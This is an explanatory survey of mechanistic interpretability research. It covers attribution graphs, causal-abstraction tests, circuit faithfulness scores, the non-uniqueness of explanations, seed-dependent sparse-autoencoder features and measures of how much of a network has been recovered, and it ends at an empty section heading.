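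A diagram of all these links is an attribution graph, and even for a short prompt it can have millions of them. To decide which parts to keep, the researchers ignore the signs of the links and scale each feature's inputs so that they add up to 1. "Texas" then accounts for 1.8 out of 3.5, or 51%, of the input to "say Austin". If "Dallas" accounts for half the input to "Texas", its influence on "say Austin" by that path is 0.5 × 0.51, or about 26%. With the scaled links in a matrix $M$, a single calculation adds up the influence along paths of every length:

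$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

The program removes the nodes and links with the least influence on the answer. In one example, the loosest setting left 236 nodes, the default left 55 and the strictest left 27. As the settings got stricter, the completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, fell from 0.87 to 0.70 and then 0.58. Other pruned graphs have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

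The graph is still too much to take in, so the researchers group features by hand into supernodes. For example, when the model has to complete the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this task, so the three can share a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods of grouping, but none produced all the groups they needed. The links are calculated mechanically, but the grouping depends on judgment, so two careful people could draw different diagrams from the same graph.

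### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have worked out the state first, or it might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin. In a simplified form, the graph looks like this:

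| Line | Feature group | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Dallas" | The word "Dallas" |
| 2 | "capital" | The word "capital" |
| 3 | "Texas" | Line 1 |
| 4 | "say a capital" | Line 2 |
| 5 | "say Austin" | Lines 3 and 4 |

The model then outputs "Austin". The full graph also has a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that doesn't go through Texas, so the model seems to use both methods at once.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested the graph by intervening on Haiku itself. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku gave an answer that wasn't a capital.

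For a stricter test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppression alone, because damaging a network can change its answer for many reasons but is very unlikely to produce the capital of the substituted state by accident. The swap also worked with places that aren't US states, though some of these required activating the substituted features more strongly.

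Arora and colleagues traced the same question in another company's model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using its ordinary neurons instead of transcoders, and got a similar result. Of the 257 neurons with the most influence, they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Haiku: the five in the table and one for "state". Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's answer. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. The match with Haiku is somewhat less striking because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, knowing what the earlier graph looked like.

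### Rhymes and sums

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break, before the model began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. The "rabbit" features also affected words before the rhyme. They made "like" more probable, and suppressing them led to a different phrase that suited "habit".

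The researchers then switched on features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70% of the time. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the original poem, the same intervention at any other position had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the transcoder has no features for some of the words.

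Haiku adds numbers using parallel paths, unlike the method taught in school. On 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5, and together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98. It had kept the rough size of the sum but apparently added 9 to 9 for the last digit. When they suppressed the final 9 instead, adding 6 to 6 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

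The final-digit path includes features for particular pairs, such as "6 + 9", and the network has a good reason to need them. A feature adds up its inputs, so its response to a pair of numbers is a contribution from the first plus a contribution from the second. If $r(x, y)$ is the total, then

$$r(1,4) + r(2,3) = r(1,3) + r(2,4)$$

If a feature is active (has a positive total) for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A single step therefore can't detect "the sum is 5" in general. The network first has to detect narrower combinations and then merge them.

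The "6 + 9" feature was active in unexpected places, including academic citations. The journal *Polymer* published its volume 36 in 1995, which the model can calculate by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced "6 + 9" with "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This result is some of the best evidence that a network reuses a link the way a program reuses a rule.

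### Why a head attends where it does

Freezing attention keeps the arithmetic simple but removes part of the explanation. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that a head attended to it because it came after "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B without showing how the model identified 1945 as the right year. For GPT-2's sentence about Mary and John, a graph of this kind would miss the most important part of the circuit, which is how the name movers come to attend to Mary.

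The calculation of attention does split into features, but in pairs. A head scores each earlier position by combining the activations there with those at the current position, using a fixed matrix $W$. If $u_i$ are the features at the current position and $v_j$ those at the earlier one, the score is

$$\Big(\sum_i u_i\Big)^{\!\top} W \Big(\sum_j v_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} u_i^{\top} W v_j$$

In the Sally example, a large term might pair "this word is Aunt" with "the word before this was Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, which Anthropic published in July 2025, presents a method based on such pairs and adds the results to attribution graphs. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts a public circuit-tracing tool, reports in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the tool now includes attention as well.

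Splitting attention scores into pairs of features produces many more links to trace. With 200 active features at each of two positions, a single head's score has 40,000 terms. Several heads also often contribute to the same link. In one example from *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), explaining 80% of a link between two features in GPT-2 took more than forty heads, compared with five in a version retrained to use less attention.

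Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, object that circuit tracing is resource-intensive and too often relies on prompts written to trigger a particular behaviour. They trained an image model on the attention patterns that three code-writing models produced when processing ordinary Java files. From the patterns alone, they could predict whether a completion would be correct with 55% to 70% accuracy, depending on the task. This method takes few resources and can be used to choose which attention heads to trace, but it doesn't explain how a model reached its answer.

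### Automating the search

Searching for links was the easiest part to automate. In 2023 Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers behind the GPT-2 circuit, and colleagues published a program called ACDC, which starts at the output and works backwards. It disables each connection in turn and restores it only if the output changes by more than a set amount. Attribution graphs are faster because they estimate all the links from a few passes through the network. Anthropic has released a free library for making these graphs, and many of the 2026 papers use it.

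Labelling and grouping took longer to automate. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, write related prompts and group features that respond to them in similar ways. *ADAG* (2026) groups neurons by the inputs that activate them and the outputs they promote, then has a language model describe each group.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler method, giving GPT-5 mini a short description of each feature and asking it to sort the features into groups. This costs 5 to 60 cents per graph, depending on the graph's size, while a researcher can take an hour or two to do the same work. They tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, with 100 questions like the one about Dallas, half about US states and half about countries. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate state or country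 in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it missed features that were present. Suppressing the state or country groups made the right answer less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

In those 100 cases, the researchers knew which step to look for. To see whether the method could find something new, they made graphs for 1,000 snippets of Wikipedia and had a language model pick the ten most promising. They judged two of these interesting. In one, the prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active although the text hadn't mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". This might be planning, as the researchers suggest, or an association between "North Fork" and rivers. An intervention could help distinguish these explanations.

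The sorting step uses only the descriptions and ignores the links, and Patel and colleagues found its labels too coarse for arithmetic. Known circuits are also a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent could seem to discover a circuit it has only memorized. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the Mary and John circuit and cites the "canonical" heads from published work.

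Other work in 2026 improved the replacement model. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets all layers share one budget of active features per token instead of giving each layer its own. With 360 features per token, this raised the share of influence that reaches the answer without passing through an error term, but only by 0.04. Piotrowski built replacement models from a network's own most active neurons, with small learned corrections for the neurons left out.

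Researchers have also adapted the graphs to new targets. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies them to a model that takes in pictures as well as text. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces back from a detector that looks for a concept inside the model, rather than from the next word. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the graphs to image generators, which turn noise into a picture over many steps. Each of its graphs explains only one feature at one place and step.

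### How the links differ from rules

MYCIN multiplies a rule's strength by the certainty of its weakest premise, much as an attribution graph multiplies a weight by the strength of a feature. Because MYCIN uses the weakest premise, a rule does nothing if any premise fails. A feature adds up its inputs, so a strong input can make up for a missing one. In the invented example, "say Austin" would have been active even without "say a capital", because its other inputs add up to 1.7, which is above the threshold of 1.5.

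A link shows that one step caused the next, but not that the inference is valid. If training had connected Dallas to Oklahoma, the graph would contain the same kind of link as it does for Texas. A reader could notice the error by checking the labels against a map, but would be relying on knowledge that isn't in the graph.

*Circuit Insights* (2025) separates a link between transcoder features into the source feature's activation, which depends on the input, and a product of two directions, which is the same for every input. This fixed part is the closest thing in the graph to a stored rule. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest fixed weights are only interference between features that are never active together. Giving more weight to features that are often active together makes the connections easier to interpret, but misses cases where one feature keeps another inactive.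 Links that pass through attention also change with every prompt.

Assembling a general rule from graphs of single prompts is hard because different features can do the same job. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Lindsey and colleagues asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The three languages seemed to share some groups of features. Of the 27 features in those groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

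Addition comes closest to having rules, partly because researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Among the features active on those sums, most of the fixed weights make sense. For example, the feature "say a number ending in 5" receives input from both "6 + 9" and "7 + 8". The researchers still mislabelled features when they worked from ordinary text. They thought the "6 + 9" feature detected sums ending in 5, and only noticed the difference when they tested it on every sum. They couldn't run such a complete test for a concept like "harmful request", because nobody can list every possible input.

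MYCIN could also explain why it had ruled out streptococcus, because its history tree recorded the condition that failed. An attribution graph normally shows only active features, so it doesn't show why something didn't happen. Haiku, for example, has "can't answer" features that are suppressed by features for familiar people and questions. When it makes up an answer about a stranger, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features stayed off, but the graph doesn't include them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin, which they could do only because they already suspected what was missing.

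## Whether a trace shows what the network really did

When MYCIN recorded that a bacterium belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, it had just executed Rule 037, so nobody needed an experiment to find out whether that rule was responsible. Researchers, by contrast, assemble an attribution graph or a circuit after the network has run, and it may reach the right answer by a different route from the network's. It is a hypothesis about the network's computation, which they test by intervening on the network.

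### Removing parts and swapping them

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a part's activation with a value that carries no information about the prompt. The choice of value can affect the result. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 5 and 6. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which later layers have never received from that neuron, so the answer may change even if the neuron was contributing nothing useful. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average over many prompts, perhaps 5.5. Resampling uses the neuron's activation on another prompt, called the donor, so the replacement is at least a value the network really produces.

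Researchers can ablate (disable) one part of a network to see whether the network needs it, or ablate everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the circuit alone can produce the answer. Both tests can mislead. GPT-2's name mover heads looked unimportant when researchers ablated them, because backup heads took over. And a circuit that can produce the answer by itself isn't necessarily what the network relied on.

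Patching in activations from another prompt is a stricter test if the hypothesis predicts a specific new answer, as in the swap that changed "Austin" to "Sacramento".

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction makes such predictions systematic. A researcher writes down a simple algorithm, chooses the part of the network that supposedly holds one of its variables, and checks whether changing the variable and changing that part have the same effect on the output.

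*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from addition. The algorithm adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and notes whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64 it carries and gets 91. For 18 + 11 it doesn't carry and gets 29. If it did the first sum with the second sum's carry, which is zero, it would get 81. To test whether certain activations in the network hold the carry, a researcher runs the network on both sums, copies those activations from the second run into the first, and checks whether the network answers 81.

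In general, let $v(s)$ be the variable's value on a source input $s$, and let $A(b, v)$ be the algorithm's answer on a base input $b$ when someone sets the variable to $v$. If $N(b \leftarrow s)$ is the network's answer after the matching swap, a perfect match requires

$$N(b \leftarrow s) = A(b,\, v(s)) \quad \text{for every pair } b, s$$

The share of pairs for which this holds is the interchange intervention accuracy.

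A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers usually convert the layer's activations into new coordinates and swap one of those. An alignment map performs the conversion and reverses it after the swap. Distributed alignment search, the standard method, trains the map until the network's answers after swaps agree with the algorithm's. But training may produce this agreement even when the network works differently from the algorithm.

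How serious this is depends on which maps the researcher allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under a few assumptions, if the map can be any reversible function, it can match any algorithm to any network. The main assumptions are that the network solves the task, that each layer's state still identifies the input, and that for each possible answer, some state of the layer produces it. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough map can then carry out the algorithm itself, because it can identify the inputs, compute what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and select a state that makes the network give that answer.

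The researchers also trained such maps on language models doing a task like the one about Mary and John. The maps reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. But they failed on test sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training, so testing on new material can expose this kind of false match. Linear maps, which can only rotate the coordinates, did better as the model learned the task. This makes them seem more trustworthy, although the researchers say they can't formally justify that intuition.

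### A false match with a linear map

Even linear maps can create a link that the network doesn't use, as *Parasite Features* explains with a thought experiment.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers, $g$ and $n$. The first, $g$, is −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", but no later layer uses it. The network writes "is" if $n$ is negative and "are" if it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so $n = -1$ for both. A researcher could instead describe the layer by $g$ and $d = n - g$, which loses no information because $n = g + d$. For "the man", $g = -1$ and $d = 0$. If the researcher changes $g$ to 1, its value for "the woman", and leaves $d$ alone, then $n = g + d = 1$ and the network writes "the man are". Gender now seems to control whether the verb is plural, but only because of the choice of coordinates.

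The researchers trained a map that produced this nonsensical effect in Pythia-1b, a small language model. They found what looks like the same problem in a plausible case, the carry in addition. In Llama 3.1 8B, they could not find the carry with maps that only rotated the coordinates, but they succeeded at some layers with maps that could also stretch and skew two of them. When they deleted both of those coordinates, however, the model's accuracy on sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The swap could therefore control the carry through coordinates that the model barely needed. The model may have compensated for the deletion, as GPT-2 did with its backup heads, so this is strong but not conclusive evidence that the match was false.

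### A score that can prefer the worse circuit

Automated searches for circuits usually have no known algorithm to check their results against. They look for a small set of connections that reproduces the network's output when everything else is ablated. The score for how well a circuit does this is called "faithfulness". Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* whether a higher score reliably identifies the better of two circuits.

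For a circuit $S$ in a model $M$, their main score compares the probabilities that the two assign to each possible answer:

$$F(S) = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

A higher $F$ is better, and a perfect match scores zero. The researchers compared this score with held-out behaviour, $Q$, which is usually the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model. (For a task about choosing a later year, they counted any year that was late enough.) To calculate $Q$, they always replaced the signals outside the circuit with signals from donor prompts. The score misranks two circuits, $B$ and $W$, if

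$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B)$$

They compared only circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit might do better by keeping more of the model. They made some of the circuits by replacing parts of known circuits with other parts. This involved no search, so any misranking had to come from the evaluation. With donor signals, the worse of two edited circuits scored higher in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs, depending on which of four language tasks they tested.

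They also ran four automated search methods on the same tasks. The table gives the share of pairs in which the score preferred the worse circuit, with the average loss in $Q$, in percentage points, in brackets:

| Search method | Donor signals | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
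| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Choosing at random would get about half of the pairs wrong, so the score is informative, and with donor signals its mistakes usually lead to only small losses. Some of these mistakes may not be failures of the score. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 51% and "John" 49%, a circuit with those figures reversed is almost identical by KL divergence but gives the other answer. A circuit that gives "Mary" 90% agrees on the answer but has a much worse score. Such near-ties can't easily explain the largest losses, though. Among edited circuits for the task about years, the score with zero ablation ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

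Geng and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and ablation changes those signals. A circuit may then score well because it happens to work with the changed signals.

To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the mistake also appeared on new prompts and led to a loss of at least half a point. For each pair, they tried restoring the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that made the score rank the better circuit higher on both the original and new prompts. In 60 cases, they needed to restore signals at only about 5% of the places where they entered, typically the inputs to a single component.

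This is good evidence that the surrounding signals affect which circuit ranks higher. It doesn't show that restoring them gives a better score in general, because the researchers tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and a similar search might well have reversed some correct rankings. They also note that the restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed. $Q$ has a related weakness because it measures whether a circuit gives the model's answers, and two different mechanisms can do that equally well.

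### How many explanations fit

A trace that passes every test researchers apply still isn't unique if an incompatible trace, which groups the network's multiplications into different steps, also passes them.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of some networks small enough to search exhaustively. One computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR out of simpler logical operations, such as

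$$(a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) \qquad \text{or} \qquad (a \land \lnot b) \lor (b \land \lnot a)$$

The network had two intermediate layers with three neurons each. The researchers tested every circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each one, they counted the ways to interpret every neuron as a logical operation consistent with its activations. There were about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.

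They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where swaps had the predicted effects. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even causal abstraction, a stricter test than checking outputs, didn't show which algorithm the network used.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, and the networks were given slightly noisy versions of these. A richer task, in which a network learned several logical operations at once, reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four operations brought no clear further reduction. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as each intermediate layer grew from two neurons to five. In a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. Nobody can do such a count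 for a language model, so it isn't known how many explanations of one would pass equally thorough tests. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity wasn't enough to identify a single explanation.

### Features that depend on the random seed

The labels in a trace can vary as well as its links. A sparse autoencoder starts training from random weights determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their seeds, then matched up the features in each pair and counted those whose directions were close. Only 42% of features matched closely in autoencoders with about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M, and 30% in those with about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B.

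Many of the features without a counterpart were still readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A trace that used this feature might be clear, but a trace built with another seed would have to describe the same activations in other terms. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations but shouldn't be treated as a list of the features the model uses.

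Later work suggests that the disagreement is less serious than it appears from those percentages. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and matched their features using a looser rule. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions.

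Together, the unstable features from each run covered much the same region of the space of activations, but each run divided that region differently. If so, a trace could record that the activation lay in that region without relying on any one run's way of dividing it, but that would be less specific than naming a feature.

Features can be readable even when a network has learned nothing, which further weakens readability as evidence of what the network really did. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models whose weights had been replaced with random numbers. In many settings, automatically generated descriptions of the features the autoencoders found were about as accurate as those for trained models. But the features from random networks mostly responded to one particular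 word or piece of a word, and they didn't become more abstract in later layers as the trained models' features did.

An autoencoder can also look convincing when some of its own parts are random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set either the features' directions or the patterns that activate them to random values and left them fixed, or kept the directions close to random ones. The best of these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73 and 0.72 respectively. The researchers also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth recovered 43%.

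Other measures are better at detecting a random network. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares how features relate to one another and finds very little similarity between random and trained models. Autoencoders can therefore still be useful, but a sensible label and a good reconstruction aren't enough to show that the network computes with a feature. An experiment like the one on Dallas and Sacramento adds evidence that neither provides.

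### Checking every step

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose axioms that any explanation of a network should meet. They apply the axioms to a small transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT.

A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each with two parts joined by "or", and the question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies them all. For example,

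$$(x_0 \lor x_1) \land (x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$$

is satisfiable, because making $x_1$ true satisfies both clauses. The researchers' formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, which allows 32 assignments. After training on 1.2 million formulas, a transformer with two layers was right on 99.76% of the rest.

They worked out its method mostly from its attention patterns and MLP neurons. In the first layer, the second variable in each clause attends mainly to itself and the first variable. The second layer attends mainly to the positions of those second variables. This suggests that the first layer turns the formula into a list of clauses. In the second layer, only 34 of the 512 MLP neurons matter. Each responds to formulas that particular assignments satisfy, and one strongly active neuron is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable". The network therefore checks the possible assignments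 and answers "satisfiable" if any of them works. Much more efficient methods exist for large 2-SAT problems, but this one is practical with 32 assignments.

To check the explanation, the researchers needed a function $\alpha$ that translates activations into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and a function $\gamma$ that translates symbols back into activations. Let $z_i$ be the network's state after step $i$, and let $h_i$ be the same step in the explanation. Two of the axioms then require, for all but a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, that

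$$\alpha_i(z_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(z_{i-1}))$$

$$\text{output from } \gamma_i\big(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(z_{i-1}))\big) = \text{output from } z_i$$

The upper line means that the explanation predicts the network's next internal state. The lower line means that the explanation can replace the step without changing the final answer. The other two axioms require the same when the explanation has run from the start, because small errors at each step could add up.

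The researchers tried two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other used decision trees, which also allow a successful assignment to turn a neuron off. The error rates for individual steps were as follows:

| Step | Wrong internal state | Changed answer after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the formula into clauses | under 0.01% | 4.2% |
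| Testing assignments, simple lists | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Testing assignments, decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Combining the results | 0.4% | 0.4% |

An internal state counts as wrong if the description is mistaken about even one of the 34 neurons, so 18.2% is less bad than it sounds. But the simple lists predict the neurons less accurately while preserving the answer better, so a researcher who checked only the answers would have chosen the less accurate account of the network's internal states. Causal abstraction, as people usually apply it, has this weakness because it compares outputs after swaps without directly comparing internal states.

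The result still depends on how neuron activity is translated into symbols and back. When the researchers converted the symbols back, they had to give every active neuron a value of 2, well above the 0.5 that counted as active. Without this, replacing the step changed the answer for 24.9% of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5% with the lists. The first step is almost perfect only if "$x_0$ or $x_1$" counts as the same clause as "$x_1$ or $x_0$". If the order matters, the error rises to about 85%. Ignoring the order is reasonable here because it doesn't affect the logic and has little effect on the second layer, but it won't always be so easy to decide which differences to ignore.

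Palumbo and colleagues regard their axioms as a minimum that may not always be sufficient. Researchers have not agreed on a standard, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues proposed another framework for evaluating explanations. Even so, the 2-SAT network shows that a trace of a neural network can have steps as clear as MYCIN's, with a measured error rate for each. For a given formula, the trace would list the clauses, the neurons that found a satisfying assignment, and the answer.

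### Several true descriptions

MYCIN also had more than one true description. A doctor could describe a consultation in terms of rules, and an engineer in terms of machine instructions. This wasn't a defect, because the instructions carried out the rules and an engineer could show how. Likewise, a log of a network's multiplications is compatible with a graph of its features if the features correctly summarise the multiplications.

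Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that explanations at different levels can coexist, so they compared only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. They also mention a harder case, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in terms of different quantities but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. If two traces of a network predicted the same result for every possible intervention, choosing between them might be equally harmless.

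Two traces that have passed the same tests so far may still predict different results for an intervention that nobody has tried, and then at least one of them is wrong. Some people would accept either trace as long as it helped them predict and control the network, and for many purposes that is enough. But if one trace attributed a loan refusal to unpaid debts and another to the applicant's postcode, the applicant would need to know which the network had used, even if both traces reproduced the decision perfectly.

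## How much of a large network has been recovered

An accurate trace can still leave out most of what happened. Completeness is easy to measure for MYCIN, because you can count the rules that fired and check how many appear in the explanation. Researchers have no agreed list of the steps inside a language model, so they have to decide what to count. Their figures range from less than 0.01% to about 90%, mostly because they are percentages of different things.

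### Labels, variance and prediction error

The simplest measure is the share of a network's units that have a readable label, and this share has risen greatly. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* rated neurons in a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B found one main job for about 90% of neuron poles, and Cammarata reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters. But the labels fit weak activations less well. For example, one neuron fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages and for steam engines.

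For a sparse autoencoder, researchers can make the dictionary as large as they like, so the number of labelled features means little. They measure how well it rebuilds the activations instead. If $a$ is the real list of activations at some position, $\hat{a}$ the reconstruction and $\bar{a}$ the average over all positions, then

$$\text{variance explained} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert a - \bar{a} \rVert^2}$$

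Large activations dominate this score whether or not they matter for the answer. A good score can also come from the wrong features, as Korznikov and colleagues found with artificial activations.

A more direct test is to replace the model's real activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse its predictions get. The predictions are scored by the loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3 to about 5%.

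Turning a rise in loss into a percentage requires a baseline, and the choice makes a big difference. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, the reconstruction raises it to 3, and setting the activations to zero would raise it to 13. The most common score, "loss recovered", compares the damage with that worst case:

$$1 - \frac{3 - 2}{13 - 2} \approx 91\%$$

The blog post *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) instead divides the increase in loss by the original loss, which would give a score of $1 - (3-2)/2 = 50\%$ here. It warns against comparing such scores across papers without converting them.

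### Lost training compute

Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that linear scales make reconstructions look much better than they are. Deleting a layer's activations does so much damage that scoring over 90% against that baseline is fairly easy. A given rise in loss is also more serious for a good model than for a bad one, because each further improvement takes more training. Bushnaq prefers to measure the compute needed to train a model that predicts only as well as the original does with the reconstruction substituted in.

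The conversion needs a scaling law, which is a curve relating loss to training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted a well-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). For models that use their compute efficiently, their constants imply that if the loss rises from $L$ to $L'$, the fraction of compute left is

$$\frac{C'}{C} \approx \left(\frac{L - 1.69}{L' - 1.69}\right)^{6.5}$$

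where 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A rise from 4.5 to 5.0 leaves about a third of the compute. A rise from 2.0 to 2.5 leaves about 0.2%. The reconstruction that scored 91% on one scale and 50% on the other, with a rise from 2 to 3, leaves less than 0.01%.

These results depend heavily on the constants, which vary with the model and the text. Neel Nanda replied to Bushnaq that finding the right curve for a given model is difficult, and guessed that an autoencoder can be useful even if it loses a lot of effective compute.

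The best result Bushnaq knew of in 2024 came from OpenAI, where Leo Gao and colleagues had trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. With the autoencoder's reconstruction inserted at one layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. Bushnaq guessed that for most other autoencoders the equivalent figure was between 1% and 10%, or even less. Tracing a circuit requires reconstructions at several layers, which could worsen the predictions further. Gao agreed that "loss recovered", another measure of reconstruction quality, gives misleadingly high numbers.

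The 10% figure doesn't mean the autoencoder captured a tenth of GPT-4's mechanisms. According to another reply in the thread, a large model might lose 95% of its circuits and still get most of the common tokens roughly right. The missing mechanisms could be the ones that handle rare and difficult cases, which are often what people want to understand. A perfect score isn't much use on its own either, because an unlabelled copy of the activations would get one.

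### How often a graph gives insight

Ameisen and colleagues trained a 30-million-feature transcoder on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 22%. They also built a replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer research model. When they ran the replacement without the error terms that force it to agree with the original, its most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts.

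In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs had given them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is the share of investigations they judged successful, on prompts they had chosen, and not the share of Haiku they understood. They wrote that even their successful case studies captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method did worse on long prompts and obscure topics. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, added that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of only tens of words.

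Automation has since made the graphs take less work to read, but the success rate still depends on the prompts. Patel and colleagues succeeded far more often with simple geography questions than with snippets of Wikipedia.

### Better scores in 2026

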